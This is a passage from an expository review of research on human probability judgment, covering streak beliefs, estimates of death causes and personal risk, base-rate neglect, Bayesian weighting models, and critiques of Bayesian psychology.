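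These results vindicate the belief that hot hands exist, but people may still misjudge their size. *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* (2015) says two of the 1985 findings still hold to some extent: fans think the effect is much larger than it is, and they see streaks of skill in random sequences. Benjamin, who combined the results of the bookbag experiments, wrote that the correction reopened the question of whether people's beliefs are biased but did not answer it.

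Basketball players may judge the hot hand fairly well. Players in the Cornell experiment also bet on shots, and the 1985 analysis found that they couldn't predict the outcomes. But when Miller and Sanjurjo pooled the bets, the shooters' hit rate was about 7 percentage points higher when the bettor had predicted a hit. In another experiment, semi-professional players ranked their teammates by how much each one's shooting improved after three hits in a row. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.60 with the improvements measured in a shooting test they hadn't watched.

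### What people see in a short sequence

Hahn and Warren (2009), in *Perceptions of randomness*, argue that some intuitions about coin flips that seem mistaken fit what people experience. People see only a finite number of flips and can hold only a few outcomes in short-term memory at a time. Under these limits, some patterns are less likely to turn up than others.

Four coin flips are equally likely to produce four heads in a row (HHHH) or three heads followed by a tail (HHHT). But in a series of 20 flips, HHHH appears at least once about 48% of the time and HHHT about 75% of the time, because runs of heads overlap. In the table of three flips, HH and HT each occur four times, but HHH contains two of the HHs, so HH appears in only three of the eight sequences and HT in four. Someone who notices only whether a pattern has appeared will correctly conclude that HHHH is rarer.

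This doesn't help a gambler who has just seen three heads, because the next flip is equally likely to complete either pattern. In 2010, Yanlong Sun, Ryan Tweney and Hongbin Wang criticised the account's treatment of the gambler's fallacy. Hahn and Warren replied in *Why three heads are a better bet than four* (2010) that they had only argued that the fallacy was a less serious error than it seemed. Farmer, Warren and Hahn still call the belief mistaken in *Who "Believes" in the Gambler's Fallacy and Why?*

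The bias Miller and Sanjurjo described is another way experience could mislead people. Someone who remembers the share of heads after heads in each of many short sequences, but forgets how many flips each share came from, will get an average below 50%. Both accounts explain why experience might not correct the gambler's fallacy, but neither easily explains why about half of the roulette players favoured the numbers that had come up most.

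People are also poor at recognising random sequences, partly because such sequences provide little evidence that they are random. Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted by an unknown amount, with every weighting equally likely. Five heads in ten flips favour the fair coin by a likelihood ratio of only 2.7, while ten heads favour a weighted coin by a ratio of 93. Even an equal split is weak evidence for a fair coin, because a slightly weighted coin would often produce one too. The experiments in *Why Are People Bad At Randomness* compared such judgments with easier ones about coins, and people did equally well on both when the evidence was equally strong.

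### Streaks outside the casino

Coin flips and roulette spins are unusual because each outcome is independent of the ones before it. In many climates, a rainy day makes another more likely, and a forager who finds one ripe fig has probably found a tree with more. In other sequences, an outcome becomes less likely after it occurs. Each fig the forager picks leaves fewer on the branch, and each ace dealt from a deck makes the next less likely. A prior that treats successive events as related may therefore match most of the environment, as people's priors about life spans do, but still give wrong predictions for coins and roulette wheels.

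Skill and chance may also call for different expectations, because a player's confidence or fatigue can last for several shots, whereas a roulette wheel has neither. Sundali and Croson cite a simulated roulette experiment in which people were less likely to bet on a colour the longer its run, but the same people generally became more confident in their next bet as their own run of correct guesses grew. The colours and the correct guesses were equally random, so a general dislike of streaks can't explain the difference. The results fit the idea that people have learned to expect streaks from human performance and reversals from some physical processes, although the experiment didn't test where the expectations came from.

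If the gambler's fallacy is a learned habit, enough contrary experience should weaken it. In some very long laboratory series, people stopped expecting reversals and became more likely to guess the outcome they had just seen. More experienced asylum judges were also less likely to switch between granting and denying asylum from one case to the next. But as Chen and colleagues point out, experienced judges may have the same mistaken expectations and rely on them less because they understand each case better.

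## Estimating causes of death and personal risk

Nobody sees more than a tiny share of the deaths in a country, so people who estimate how many die of each cause have to rely on the few deaths they know about from their own lives or the news. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked Americans about 41 causes of death and compared their answers with official statistics.

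### From botulism to heart disease

In one experiment, students estimated how many people in the United States die of each cause in a year. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told 39 of them that car accidents kill 50,000 people a year, and another 31 that electrocution kills 1,000. The averages below are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very large guesses.

| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Estimate by students told about car accidents | Estimate by students told about electrocution |
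|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

The students knew roughly which causes were more common, but they overestimated most rare causes and underestimated common ones. The group told about car accidents went from overestimating to underestimating at about 800 deaths a year. This group also gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, which suggests that the larger number they were given acted as an anchor.

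Lichtenstein and colleagues called this flattening the primary bias. They called differences in the estimates for about equally common causes the secondary bias. For example, lightning killed slightly more people than tornadoes, but the students' estimates for tornadoes were at least five times as high as those for lightning. In another experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a well-informed civic group, compared pairs of causes. Stroke killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members thought that it killed more.

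When other students judged how many times more common one English word was than another, their ratios rose in step with the true ones, so a reluctance to write down very large numbers can't explain the flattening. People read thousands of words a day, so they have far more experience of words than of deaths.

### Skewed samples and noisy knowledge

One explanation is that people remember a skewed sample of deaths. Lichtenstein and colleagues found reports of 278 deaths by homicide, 29 by suicide and none from diabetes in 184 days of a local newspaper, although suicide killed more people than homicide and diabetes killed more than either. Causes that appeared often in the newspaper also tended to get higher estimates than their true frequency would predict. The students' acquaintances were a skewed sample too, since most were presumably young, and young people rarely die of strokes but do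 die in car accidents.

Noise alone could also produce the primary bias, as it does in Costello and Watts's model of probability estimates. Suppose that three causes kill 10, 1,000 and 100,000 people a year, and that people sometimes mix them up, so half of the answers about each cause are correct and the rest are split equally between the other two numbers. The geometric mean of the estimates is then 316 for the rarest cause and 3,162 for the most common one. The group overestimates the rare cause and underestimates the common one, even though reading about murders has not influenced anyone's answers.

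The direction of the bias also depends on how a researcher sorts the answers. In the same example, half of the people who answer "10" are judging the rarest cause, and the others are judging the two more common ones. The geometric mean of the true numbers they are judging is 316, so their estimates are too low on average. By the same reasoning, estimates of 100,000 are too high on average.

Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, found this reversal in estimates by 45 German students. On their fitted curve, the typical estimate was about 45 for a cause that kills 10 people a year and about 18,000 for one that kills 100,000. With the axes swapped, an estimate of 10 corresponds to about 61 actual deaths and an estimate of 100,000 to about 56,000. The two curves weren't perfect mirror images, so noise may not fully explain the pattern.

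Noise alone also can't explain the secondary bias. Noise should pull the estimates for tornadoes and lightning towards the middle by about the same amount, because the two are about equally common causes of death.

Hertwig and colleagues tested the explanations on 736 pairs of risks, including causes of death, types of cancer and infectious diseases. One model assumed that people know the true frequencies, but that their estimates are pulled somewhat towards the average. Another, a simple sampling model, assumed that people count cases among their family, friends and acquaintances. The researchers based its predictions on the cases that separate groups could recall. The two models fitted almost equally well. Their predictions of the share of people who chose each risk were off by about 20 percentage points on average, compared with about 27 for a model based mostly on how often newspapers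 mention each risk.

The two leading models were wrong in different ways. In 199 pairs, most people picked the less common risk. The regression model can't predict this, because regression brings two frequencies closer together without reversing their order. The recall model predicted 162 of these majority errors, but also 74 that didn't occur. Hertwig and colleagues suggested that people switch between strategies, perhaps falling back on a general sense of frequency when they can't recall a case.

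Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, examined the influence of the news more closely, using the original American data and later studies from Germany and Switzerland. The media gave too much coverage to dramatic causes of death in all three countries, but only the American participants overestimated those causes. The German and Swiss data gave moderate evidence against such a bias. Across all three datasets, the number of deaths people knew of in their own circle helped predict their judgments, even after allowing for the true frequencies. The likelihood ratio was about 120 in favour of this link, and about 6 in favour of no link with media coverage.

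These results weaken the popular idea that people fear whatever is on the news, but don't rule it out. When Pachur added eight datasets with no measure of media coverage, the evidence on whether people overestimate dramatic causes became inconclusive. The analysis also compared only the rank order of the causes, so it could not detect an exaggeration that left the order unchanged.

### Good and bad news about oneself

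People estimating their own risk of something bad have a reason to prefer a low answer. In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) tested whether this preference affects how people respond to evidence. Nineteen participants in a brain scanner estimated their risk of each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, they saw the average risk for someone in similar circumstances. In a second session, they estimated all 80 risks again.

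If someone estimates her risk of cancer at 40% and then learns that the average is 30%, the researchers count this as good news; if she starts at 10%, they count it as bad news. Fifteen of the 19 participants changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news. For each extra percentage point between the first estimate and the average, participants moved their estimates about 0.72 points after good news and 0.33 after bad news.

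Participants remembered the good and bad figures equally well, so they hadn't forgotten more of the bad ones. In half the trials, the researchers asked for the chance of *avoiding* the event, which rules out a general preference for lower numbers. Sharot and colleagues concluded that people stay optimistic because they give bad news too little weight.

### How a rational person can look optimistic

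Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argued that this pattern is a statistical artefact. In the Bayesian analysis of this task, the average risk is a base rate, which a person adjusts for what she knows about herself:

new odds = odds of the average shown × (odds of her first estimate / odds of the average she had assumed).

The ratio in brackets is the adjustment. Suppose that Elena has good reason to think that her odds of getting each of several illnesses are half the average, because she exercises and doesn't smoke. She is wrong about how common the illnesses are, and then learns that the average risk of each is 30%. Bayes' rule gives her a new estimate of about 18% for each illness.

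| Average risk Elena had assumed | Her first estimate | Her second estimate | How the experiment classifies the news | Movement towards the 30% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 18% | Good | 16 points |
| 40% | 25% | 18% | Bad | −7 points |
| 10% | 5% | 18% | Bad | 12 points |

Elena seems to respond strongly to good news and weakly to bad news, although she applies Bayes' rule correctly each time. Most of this apparent bias comes from the second row. She learned that the illness is rarer than she had thought, which is good news, but it counts as bad news in the experiment because 30% is higher than her first estimate. Even without that row, she changes her estimate more after the good news than after the bad news, though her assumption about the average was 20 points off in both cases.

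Someone with twice the average odds would show the opposite pattern. The errors would cancel if the two kinds of people were equally common, but not if most participants think, rightly or wrongly, that they are safer than average. Shah and colleagues compared people's answers with the Bayesian standard in five experiments and found no evidence of optimistic updating. They acknowledged that every available method of analysis had important weaknesses, so their results don't rule out the bias.

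### Welcome events and neutral ones

Asking people to estimate the average risk before they see it solves part of the problem, because researchers can then classify the news correctly. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (Garrett and Sharot, 2017) reported that the optimistic pattern appeared whether the researchers classified news by people's own risk or by their estimate of the average. People were also closer to the Bayesian answer after good news than after bad.

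If people merely revise downwards more easily than upwards, they should look pessimistic about welcome events, such as a promotion. Garrett and Sharot found that they were optimistic about these events as well. However, the healthy participants in *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* showed the bias only for unwelcome events, where they revised their estimates by 12.5 points after good news and 8.0 after bad. For welcome events, they revised them by 7.8 points after either kind of news. A wish for good outcomes combined with an equally strong tendency to revise downwards would produce these numbers, but the difference between the two kinds of event wasn't statistically reliable.

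In 2022, Burton, Harris, Shah and Hahn studied how people revise probability estimates for events they don't care about either way. They reported that people revised their estimates more when an event turned out to be less likely than expected, a pattern that can't come from wishful thinking. In *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, Garrett and Sharot (2023) argued that the 2022 study's design had created the pattern. The average probability in the 2022 study was about 30% on a scale from 0% to 100%, so a first estimate could be up to 70 points too high but only 30 points too low, which left more room to revise downwards.

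Garrett and Sharot also objected that the combined results left out the largest of the four experiments. When they included it, only one of four supplementary analyses still showed a reliable difference. The other three narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, which is weak evidence that there is no difference.

They then ran their own study with 100 people and 39 everyday events, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. The events' probabilities ranged from 10% to 70%, and people could answer only between 3% and 77%, which left equal room above and below that range. The main analysis found no bias for events that people rated as neutral. But one Bayesian measure showed more complete updating when events were more likely than expected, and another showed the opposite, so the result still depended partly on the method, as Shah and colleagues had warned.

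Finding no bias for neutral events also doesn't settle the question about illness. Elena's answers show the pattern because she believes her risk is below average. People have much less reason to think they are unusually unlikely to buy detergent, so a study of neutral events could avoid the artefact even if it affects studies of illness.

### What weather forecasters have

Professional weather forecasters give probabilities that match outcomes well. The US National Weather Service has included probabilities in its rain forecasts since 1965, and studies by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler in the 1970s found that it rained about 30% of the time when forecasters had said 30%. This match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. Good forecasters also distinguish wet days from dry ones. Someone who says 30% every day in a town where it rains on 30% of days is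 perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts aren't useful.

Weather forecasters find out within a day or so whether it rained, and can check their accuracy over hundreds of similar forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on only 70 of them, the error is obvious. A man who thinks he has a 10% chance of a heart attack in the next ten years, when the true figure is 20%, has to wait ten years for one result. If he stays healthy, that result favours his estimate over the correct one by a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so it can't correct him and may make him slightly more confident.

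General advice is a poor substitute for feedback. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned some students that vivid and heavily publicised deaths seem more common than they are, and asked them to allow for this. Their judgments were no better than those of students who weren't warned. The warning didn't specify how far to change any particular estimate, whereas forecasters can see the size and direction of their past errors in their records.

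The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because forecasters also have training, weather models and little reason to hope for a particular answer. Professional experience alone doesn't guarantee accuracy. Sharot and colleagues cite evidence that financial analysts expect improbably high profits and that divorce lawyers underestimate the harm divorce does. Even seeing repeated outcomes may not help someone who is sure of a wrong answer, as with the students who judged business projects.

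### Whether motivation is needed

Noisy knowledge accounts for much of people's tendency to overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones in the general population. An unrepresentative set of acquaintances can explain why they misjudge some causes more than others. Motivation isn't needed to explain these estimates, and few people have a personal reason to want strokes to be rarer than accidents.

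The case that motivation causes bias is stronger when people judge themselves. Optimism can reduce anxiety, so it may benefit people even when it makes them less careful. Optimism may also affect beliefs that have nothing to do with average risks. *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* describes an experiment by the economists David Eil and Justin Rao in which people readily revised their opinions of their own intelligence and looks after flattering information, but much less after unflattering information. Elena's problem with base rates doesn't obviously explain that result.

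Motivation therefore probably influences personal beliefs, but the illness task doesn't show how much. Analyses that fit Bayesian models to people's answers give different results even for the usual direction of this influence, and some show more pessimists than optimists. A better test would give the same figures to people who start with the same beliefs about themselves and the average but hope for opposite answers.

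## What separates accurate from biased judgments

People predict life spans fairly well and misread medical tests, but the two tasks differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference matters. The source of the probabilities, the feedback, the form of the answer and the benchmark all vary across nine kinds of judgment:

| Judgment | Source of the probabilities | Feedback | Answer | Benchmark | Groups | Individuals |
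|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday totals, such as life spans | Experience | None | A number | Real records and an assumed likelihood | Close on most topics | Most adjust to the question, but by too little for films |
| Sight, touch and movement | Experience | None or partial | A choice or a movement | Measured or estimated sensory noise | Often close | Close in the bar task, hidden personal biases elsewhere |
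| Chips and cards | Description | Sometimes | A probability | Bayes' rule with the stated numbers | Too little change on strong evidence, too much on weak | Some lean towards the evidence, others towards the prior |
| Medical tests and cabs | Description | Usually none | A probability | Bayes' rule with the stated numbers | Base-rate neglect | Some ignore the base rate, others use nearly all of it |
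| Combined events | Experience or a sketch | None | A ranking, bet or probability | Coherence | Many errors, some of which cancel | Noisier people seem to make more errors |
| Estimates after an anchor | Partial knowledge | Usually none | A number | The same question with another anchor | Pulled towards the anchor | Stronger pull on people who know little |
| Streaks | Experience and description | Immediate in roulette | A bet or decision | Independence, or corrected records | Small biases | Opposite habits among roulette players |
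| Causes of death | Acquaintances and news | Almost none | A number | Official statistics | Too high for rare causes, too low for common ones | Partly follow deaths in a person's own circle |
| Personal risk | Own beliefs and a stated average | Years later | A percentage | Disputed | More change after good news | Same pattern in 15 of the first 19 people |

Some of the contrast between accurate predictions and biased judgments comes from how researchers score the answers, because some benchmarks are stricter than others. Griffiths and Tenenbaum compared their model with the median of a few dozen answers, so one student's wild guess about a poem hardly affected the result. Studies of the conjunction fallacy count an error every time someone judges a combination of events more likely than one of those events. In Costello and Watts's first weather experiment, the answers often broke the conjunction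 rule, but their averages nearly satisfied the addition rule.

### Dividing lines and their exceptions

Both perception and conscious reasoning can produce accurate or biased judgments. Perception looks more Bayesian than reasoning mainly because of the experiments on sight and touch. When people locate an object by sight and sound, they rely too much on sight, and people underuse base rates in perceptual tasks as well as in word problems. Predicting how long a politician will stay in Congress requires conscious reasoning, and the typical answer is about right.

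The artificiality of some tasks doesn't explain the errors either. People did very well at a highly artificial task, judging the height of a bar made of floating dots while two machines pushed back against their fingers. Asylum judges and baseball umpires make familiar decisions, yet they are biased against repeating their last one. Basketball fans overrate early baskets and underrate late ones.

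A better explanation of the table is that people judge more accurately when they learn probabilities from experience than when they read them, but it also has exceptions. Passengers ride a bus for years without learning how many stops it makes, and most people who learn a base rate over many trials still give it too little weight. People can also judge accurately from descriptions, as 87% of gynecologists did on the screening problem after a short training in natural frequencies.

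Feedback does not fully explain which judgments are accurate. It helps weather forecasters, but the people who judged the bars had none, and the students who knew the probabilities for the business projects had 200 rounds of it and still gave answers that were too high. Asking for a choice instead of a probability does not fully explain the difference either. Choices can hide underinference, but most of the students who bet on dice still chose a sequence that could not be the more likely one.

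People may judge most accurately when they already know both how common things are and how reliable the evidence is, in the form that the task requires. Someone who looks at a bar while gripping it has a lifetime of practice in judging size by sight and touch. The bus passenger has plenty of experience but has never counted the stops. The table can't confirm this because its rows differ in several columns at once. A better test keeps the arithmetic the same and changes one feature at a time.

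### Twelve versions of one problem

*Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context* (Kopp, 2025) reports such a test, using data Kopp collected for a thesis in 1988. Each of 48 people at the University of Konstanz solved 12 problems with the same structure. Some were about a ball drawn from a blue or green urn, and others were about a witness to an accident with a blue or green cab. The base rate of blue averaged 15%, and the ball or witness correctly indicated the colour of the urn or cab 77.5% of the time on average. Half of the problems gave one such piece of evidence, and the rest gave three that agreed.

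| Problem | Correct answer | Average with probabilities | Average with relative frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn, one ball | 38% | 38% | 44% |
| Urn, three balls | 88% | 36% | 41% |
| Cab, one witness | 38% | 60% | 77% |
| Cab, three witnesses | 88% | 72% | 84% |

The same people inferred too little from the evidence in urn problems and neglected base rates in cab problems. Seeing three balls changed their estimates no more than seeing one, whereas hearing from three witnesses changed them more than hearing from one. Wording the problems in terms of frequencies didn't reduce the errors with single pieces of evidence, but this wording described long-run rates rather than counts of members of one imagined population. In a third set of problems, giving the base rate for drivers involved in hit-and-run accidents instead of for all cabs made no reliable difference, contrary to earlier findings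 that people pay more attention to such a base rate.

The average answer for one ball was almost perfect because opposite errors cancelled out, but most individual answers were wrong. With the probability wording, 35% of people gave roughly the base rate, 25% gave roughly the reliability of the ball, and only 29% came within three percentage points of the correct answer. With one witness, 60% repeated the witness's reliability and 2% were close to correct.

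Kopp explains the results with a model in which the prior and the evidence compete for limited attention:

log posterior odds = γ × log prior odds + (1 − γ) × log likelihood ratio.

In this model, γ is the weight people give the prior, and 1 − γ is the weight they give the evidence. Urn problems, which look like games of chance, are supposed to raise γ, and vivid witnesses are supposed to lower it. The model is Grether's equation with the two weights forced to add up to 1, whereas Bayes' rule gives each a weight of 1. Someone who weights the prior and the evidence equally therefore gives each only half the weight it should have.

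Kopp's averages don't fit a model that gives the prior a fixed weight, γ, for each kind of story. The answers for one ball, with the probability wording, imply a γ of 0.58. With that weight, the model predicts an answer of 64% for three balls, but the actual answer was 36%. The answers for one witness imply a γ of 0.28, which predicts 90% for three witnesses, but the actual answer was 72%. The weight on the prior must therefore also rise with the amount of evidence, and the model needs a separate reason for that.

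### Whether the two biases trade off

If paying more attention to the prior means paying less to the evidence, people who neglect one should overweight the other. Howe and colleagues tested this by asking people to adjust 11 bars to show how likely they thought it was that a bag contained 0% red chips, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. In the first experiment, 107 people set the bars once before seeing any chips and again after seeing four red chips and one blue.

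Researchers can estimate the weights a person gives to the prior and to the chips from the shape of the second picture that person draws for a single problem. Someone who neglects a prior that favours an even mixture puts the peak too close to the 80% that the chips suggest. Someone who underweights the chips draws a peak that is too low and wide. Just over half of the participants gave almost no weight to the prior they had drawn themselves, and about half treated the five chips as if there had been fewer.

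The two weights were almost unrelated across three experiments, with five correlations ranging from −0.04 to 0.18, none statistically reliable. Howe and colleagues had expected a trade-off but concluded that separate mental processes determine the weights. Measurement error could hide a weak relationship, but the relationship should be strong if both weights depend on a fixed amount of attention.

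In the third experiment, some people were given a prior that matched the average prior other people had drawn. Only 26% ignored it, compared with 44% of those who had to supply their own. This counts against the idea that people always use their own knowledge better than stated facts. But those who supplied a prior knew nothing about the bag, so they may not have trusted the prior they drew.

### A theory of changing weights

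*Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty* (Kopp, 2026) presents Kopp's newer theory, in which prior and evidence still compete but γ can change with experience. The theory has three levels. At the lowest, people combine the prior with the evidence. At the next, they learn from prediction errors how far to trust each source. At the highest, they learn how noisy their surroundings are. Kopp uses the theory to group familiar biases by which source gets more weight. Anchoring and underinference favor the prior, while base-rate neglect and the influence of easily remembered examples favor the evidence.

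The theory predicts that when events follow a stable pattern, vividness will first increase the weight people give to evidence and later reduce it, as they come to rely on the pattern. When events are noisy, the effect of vividness should persist or grow. A test would need many rounds in both settings, with vividness varied separately from reliability.

The updating equation also makes the more easily checked prediction that repeated identical evidence can never carry a belief beyond what one item justifies, because each new belief is a weighted average of the old one and the strength of the latest evidence. Someone who starts at 50% and sees only red chips from a bag split 70 to 30 would never go above 70%, however γ changed. In Kopp's own 1988 data, the average judgment after three witnesses with the frequency wording was 84%, although one witness could justify only about 78%. The theory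 can allow this if people treat the three witnesses as a single item of evidence, but then its predictions depend on how people group what they see.

### Many biases at once

An estimate of two weights can also be wrong because it leaves out other biases. Gonzalez-Fernandez examined this problem in the October 2026 version of his study, in which 88 people each solved 30 urn problems. In each problem, a computer picked one of 99 urns, which held 1 to 99 red balls out of 100. Participants saw one to three draws and chose a curve to show their belief about the urn, then revised the curve after three to seven more draws. In half of the problems, they earned a cent for every red ball in the urn, which gave them a reason to hope for more red balls.

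When Gonzalez-Fernandez included only two kinds of weight in his analysis, many people seemed to overinfer. He then allowed the analysis to treat people's reactions differently when a sample ended in three balls of the same colour. This eliminated 75 of 143 findings of overinference, counted across several versions of the analysis. Much of the apparent general overreaction was a reaction to streaks. He calls this the hot-hand fallacy and found it in about 65% of participants, although they were giving streaks extra weight as evidence about the urn, not predicting that a streak would continue.

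Base-rate neglect was less common, at about 31%, but it hardly ever disappeared when other biases were added. It was also the only bias that remained in the average over all participants. Some biases tended to occur in the same people. About 52% of the people who were pessimistic about the paid urns also overinferred in general, compared with 17% of the others.

The full analysis found at least one bias in all but one participant. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because a dozen independent tests at the usual 5% level would find at least one bias in about 46% of perfect Bayesians by chance. The streak effect was still the most common bias under a stricter threshold, so that result doesn't depend on the number of tests.

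People in these experiments often neglected a belief they had just reported, as did those who drew their own priors in Howe and colleagues' study. Kopp's participants used a base rate printed in an urn problem but ignored the same number in a story about cabs. "Base-rate neglect" may therefore cover two different errors, giving too little weight to one's own earlier belief and failing to see that a printed number matters.

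### The charge that Bayesian models fit anything

A theory whose weights change from one situation to the next can fit many different results, and critics have made the same complaint about Bayesian models in general. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Jones and Love argued that much Bayesian research tries to explain behaviour from rational principles alone, without any account of mental processes or the brain. They compared this to behaviourism, an older school of psychology that also left these out. Leading Bayesian modellers replied that nobody held so extreme a view.

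*Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (Bowers and Davis, 2012) focuses on the choices open to a modeller. One example is an illusion in which objects seem to move more slowly when they have less contrast with the background, as cars do in fog. A Bayesian model explains this with a prior that favours slow speeds and has more influence when the view is poor. The modellers had no direct evidence for that prior. Later experiments found that fast objects can seem even faster at low contrast, and defenders of the model replied that a prior that rises at high speeds could also fit such results.

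Researchers can also change what they assume people want. Football goalkeepers usually dive before they can see where a penalty is going, although they would save more if they waited. In one analysis, diving early was optimal because a goalkeeper feels worse about a goal after standing still than after diving. Bowers and Davis pointed out that if goalkeepers had waited, waiting would have counted as optimal under the same approach because it saves more penalties.

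Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that the critics had confused models with frameworks. A model of one task makes predictions that can fail. A framework is a set of tools for building models, and scientists keep it if it leads to new findings. They argued that a framework can't be falsified directly, and that the same is true of the theory of evolution. They also denied that Bayesians usually aim to show that people are optimal, an idea they said even the most fervent Bayesian rejects. An optimal solution helps explain why people behave as they do, just as aerodynamics helps explain a bird's wing without describing its muscles.

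They also argued that other models contain just as many choices, though they are harder to see. For example, many simulated networks that recognise words respond to the logarithm of a word's frequency only because this fits the data. And the modeller doesn't always choose freely in a Bayesian model, since Griffiths and Tenenbaum took most of their priors from real records.

Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, agreed that all models are flexible and that a framework should be judged by what it produces. They said they had never claimed Bayesian models were more flexible than others. They still objected that modellers rarely compare Bayesian models with serious rivals, and they dismissed the two-memory model that Lewandowsky and colleagues had tested as a straw man. They also argued that a theory about the problem people face, with no claim about how the mind solves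 it, is much less exciting than the titles of many papers suggest.

The distinction between models and frameworks is sound, but it limits what a successful model can prove. A good fit supports a particular prior and likelihood only if the researcher had a way to find out whether those assumptions were wrong. Ernst and Banks predicted the weights from measurements of each sense alone, so the predictions could have turned out wrong. The prior for time on hold was inferred from the answers it was meant to explain, so those answers could not test it. The cost of thinking in a resource-rational model and the amount of noise in a sampling model must also be testable before a good fit can support them.

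### The choice of tasks

A different objection, which Marcus and Davis raised in 2013, is that researchers test Bayesian models on tasks where people happen to do well. In one study, people judged whether towers of blocks would fall, and their answers matched a model that assumes people know Newton's laws but see the blocks slightly out of place. Marcus and Davis applied the model to a balance beam, which depends on the same principles of weight and distance. The model predicted that people would always be right, but many adults count the weights on each side and ignore how far they are from the middle. Marcus and Davis recommended studying one difficult subject in depth, with a wide range of tasks, instead of extending the models to ever more subjects.

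The 2012 reply by Griffiths and colleagues was published too early to address this. Its distinction between models and frameworks doesn't help much either, because each published model can pass its own test while the failures go unreported.

Researchers who look for biases have also chosen their tasks selectively, often using rare diseases with accurate tests or draws of chips that provide fairly strong evidence. When Augenblick and colleagues tested a wider range of evidence, they found that people overinfer from weak evidence. Stengard and colleagues also widened the range of tasks and found participants who hardly neglected the base rate. A count of published successes and failures therefore can't show how often people reason well in daily life.

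### How experiments separate the explanations

The main explanations make different predictions about what should happen when a researcher changes one part of a task:

| Explanation | Change to the task | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Matched or mismatched prior | Measure the prior separately, or teach a new one | Errors follow from the measured prior and shift with the new one |
| Limited time and effort | Make errors or time more expensive | Costly errors reduce bias, costly time increases it |
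| Noise or small samples | Ask the same question again | Answers vary, and their average is better than one answer |
| Problem format | Reword the problem with the same numbers | Errors fall although the evidence is unchanged |
| Motivation | Change which answer people hope for | Beliefs move towards the welcome answer |

Measuring the prior separately showed that people's errors about the pharaohs came from mistaken beliefs about ancient Egypt rather than faulty reasoning. But a single number may not describe a prior well enough. Suppose two people both expect a third of the chips in a bag to be red. One thinks the bag is nearly all one colour, probably blue, and the other thinks it holds a mixture. With priors like those in an example by Howe and colleagues, drawing one red chip should raise the first person's estimate to about 71% and the second person's to only 43%. A researcher who recorded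 "one third" for both and applied the same calculation to each would call at least one of them biased, even if both had updated correctly.

Changing the prior or the likelihood can show whether people combine the two or have only learned a response to each situation. In Körding and Wolpert's reaching task, people who see the large cloud of dots should leave 72% of any extra displacement uncorrected, given their estimates of the noise. If the displacements then become twice as variable and people practise only with the sharp dot, a Bayesian who has learned the new distribution will trust the large cloud more when it returns and leave only 39% uncorrected. Someone who has memorised a separate response for the cloud will still leave 72%. The first few reaches after the cloud returns would distinguish the two.

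Rewards help distinguish explanations that predict the same average result. The forager who finds fruit in the left tree 70% of the time also chooses that tree 70% of the time. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that people who choose this way may be drawing one sample from their beliefs. If so, they should draw more samples when a correct choice is worth more. The forager would choose the left tree 78% of the time with three samples and 84% with five.

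Bowers and Davis proposed a simpler habit of repeating a choice until it fails and then switching. Someone with this habit also goes to the left tree 70% of the time, but she always returns to a tree where she has just found fruit. Someone who draws fresh samples from settled beliefs goes left 70% of the time regardless of the last result. A record of each choice and its result can therefore distinguish the two, even though both go left equally often.

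If a higher reward doesn't make people's judgments more accurate, the error probably has a cause other than saving effort. People who think that a positive test means an 80% chance of cancer may be trying as hard as they can. Repeated wrong answers are also evidence about the cause. More than half of the students who judged business projects gave exactly 80% and 20%. Random error wouldn't make so many people give the same wrong numbers, but a shared mistake about what to calculate would.

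Moving people to a new environment shows what they have learned. Someone who has learned a prior should keep using it for a while and then adapt. Someone who has learned a shortcut for a whole class of problems, as Dasgupta and colleagues propose, should make errors whose direction depends on the problems they practised. If only the wording of the question caused the errors, people who had practised different problems would make the same ones.

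Testing whether motivation biases judgments requires keeping the numbers the same and changing only what people hope for. Gonzalez-Fernandez came close by paying people for red balls in half of the urns. Some people became optimistic about the paid urns and others pessimistic, and the pessimism caused larger errors across the group. Wishful thinking alone can't explain this pattern. But people care much less about a few cents than about their own health, so the result doesn't settle how they think about illness.
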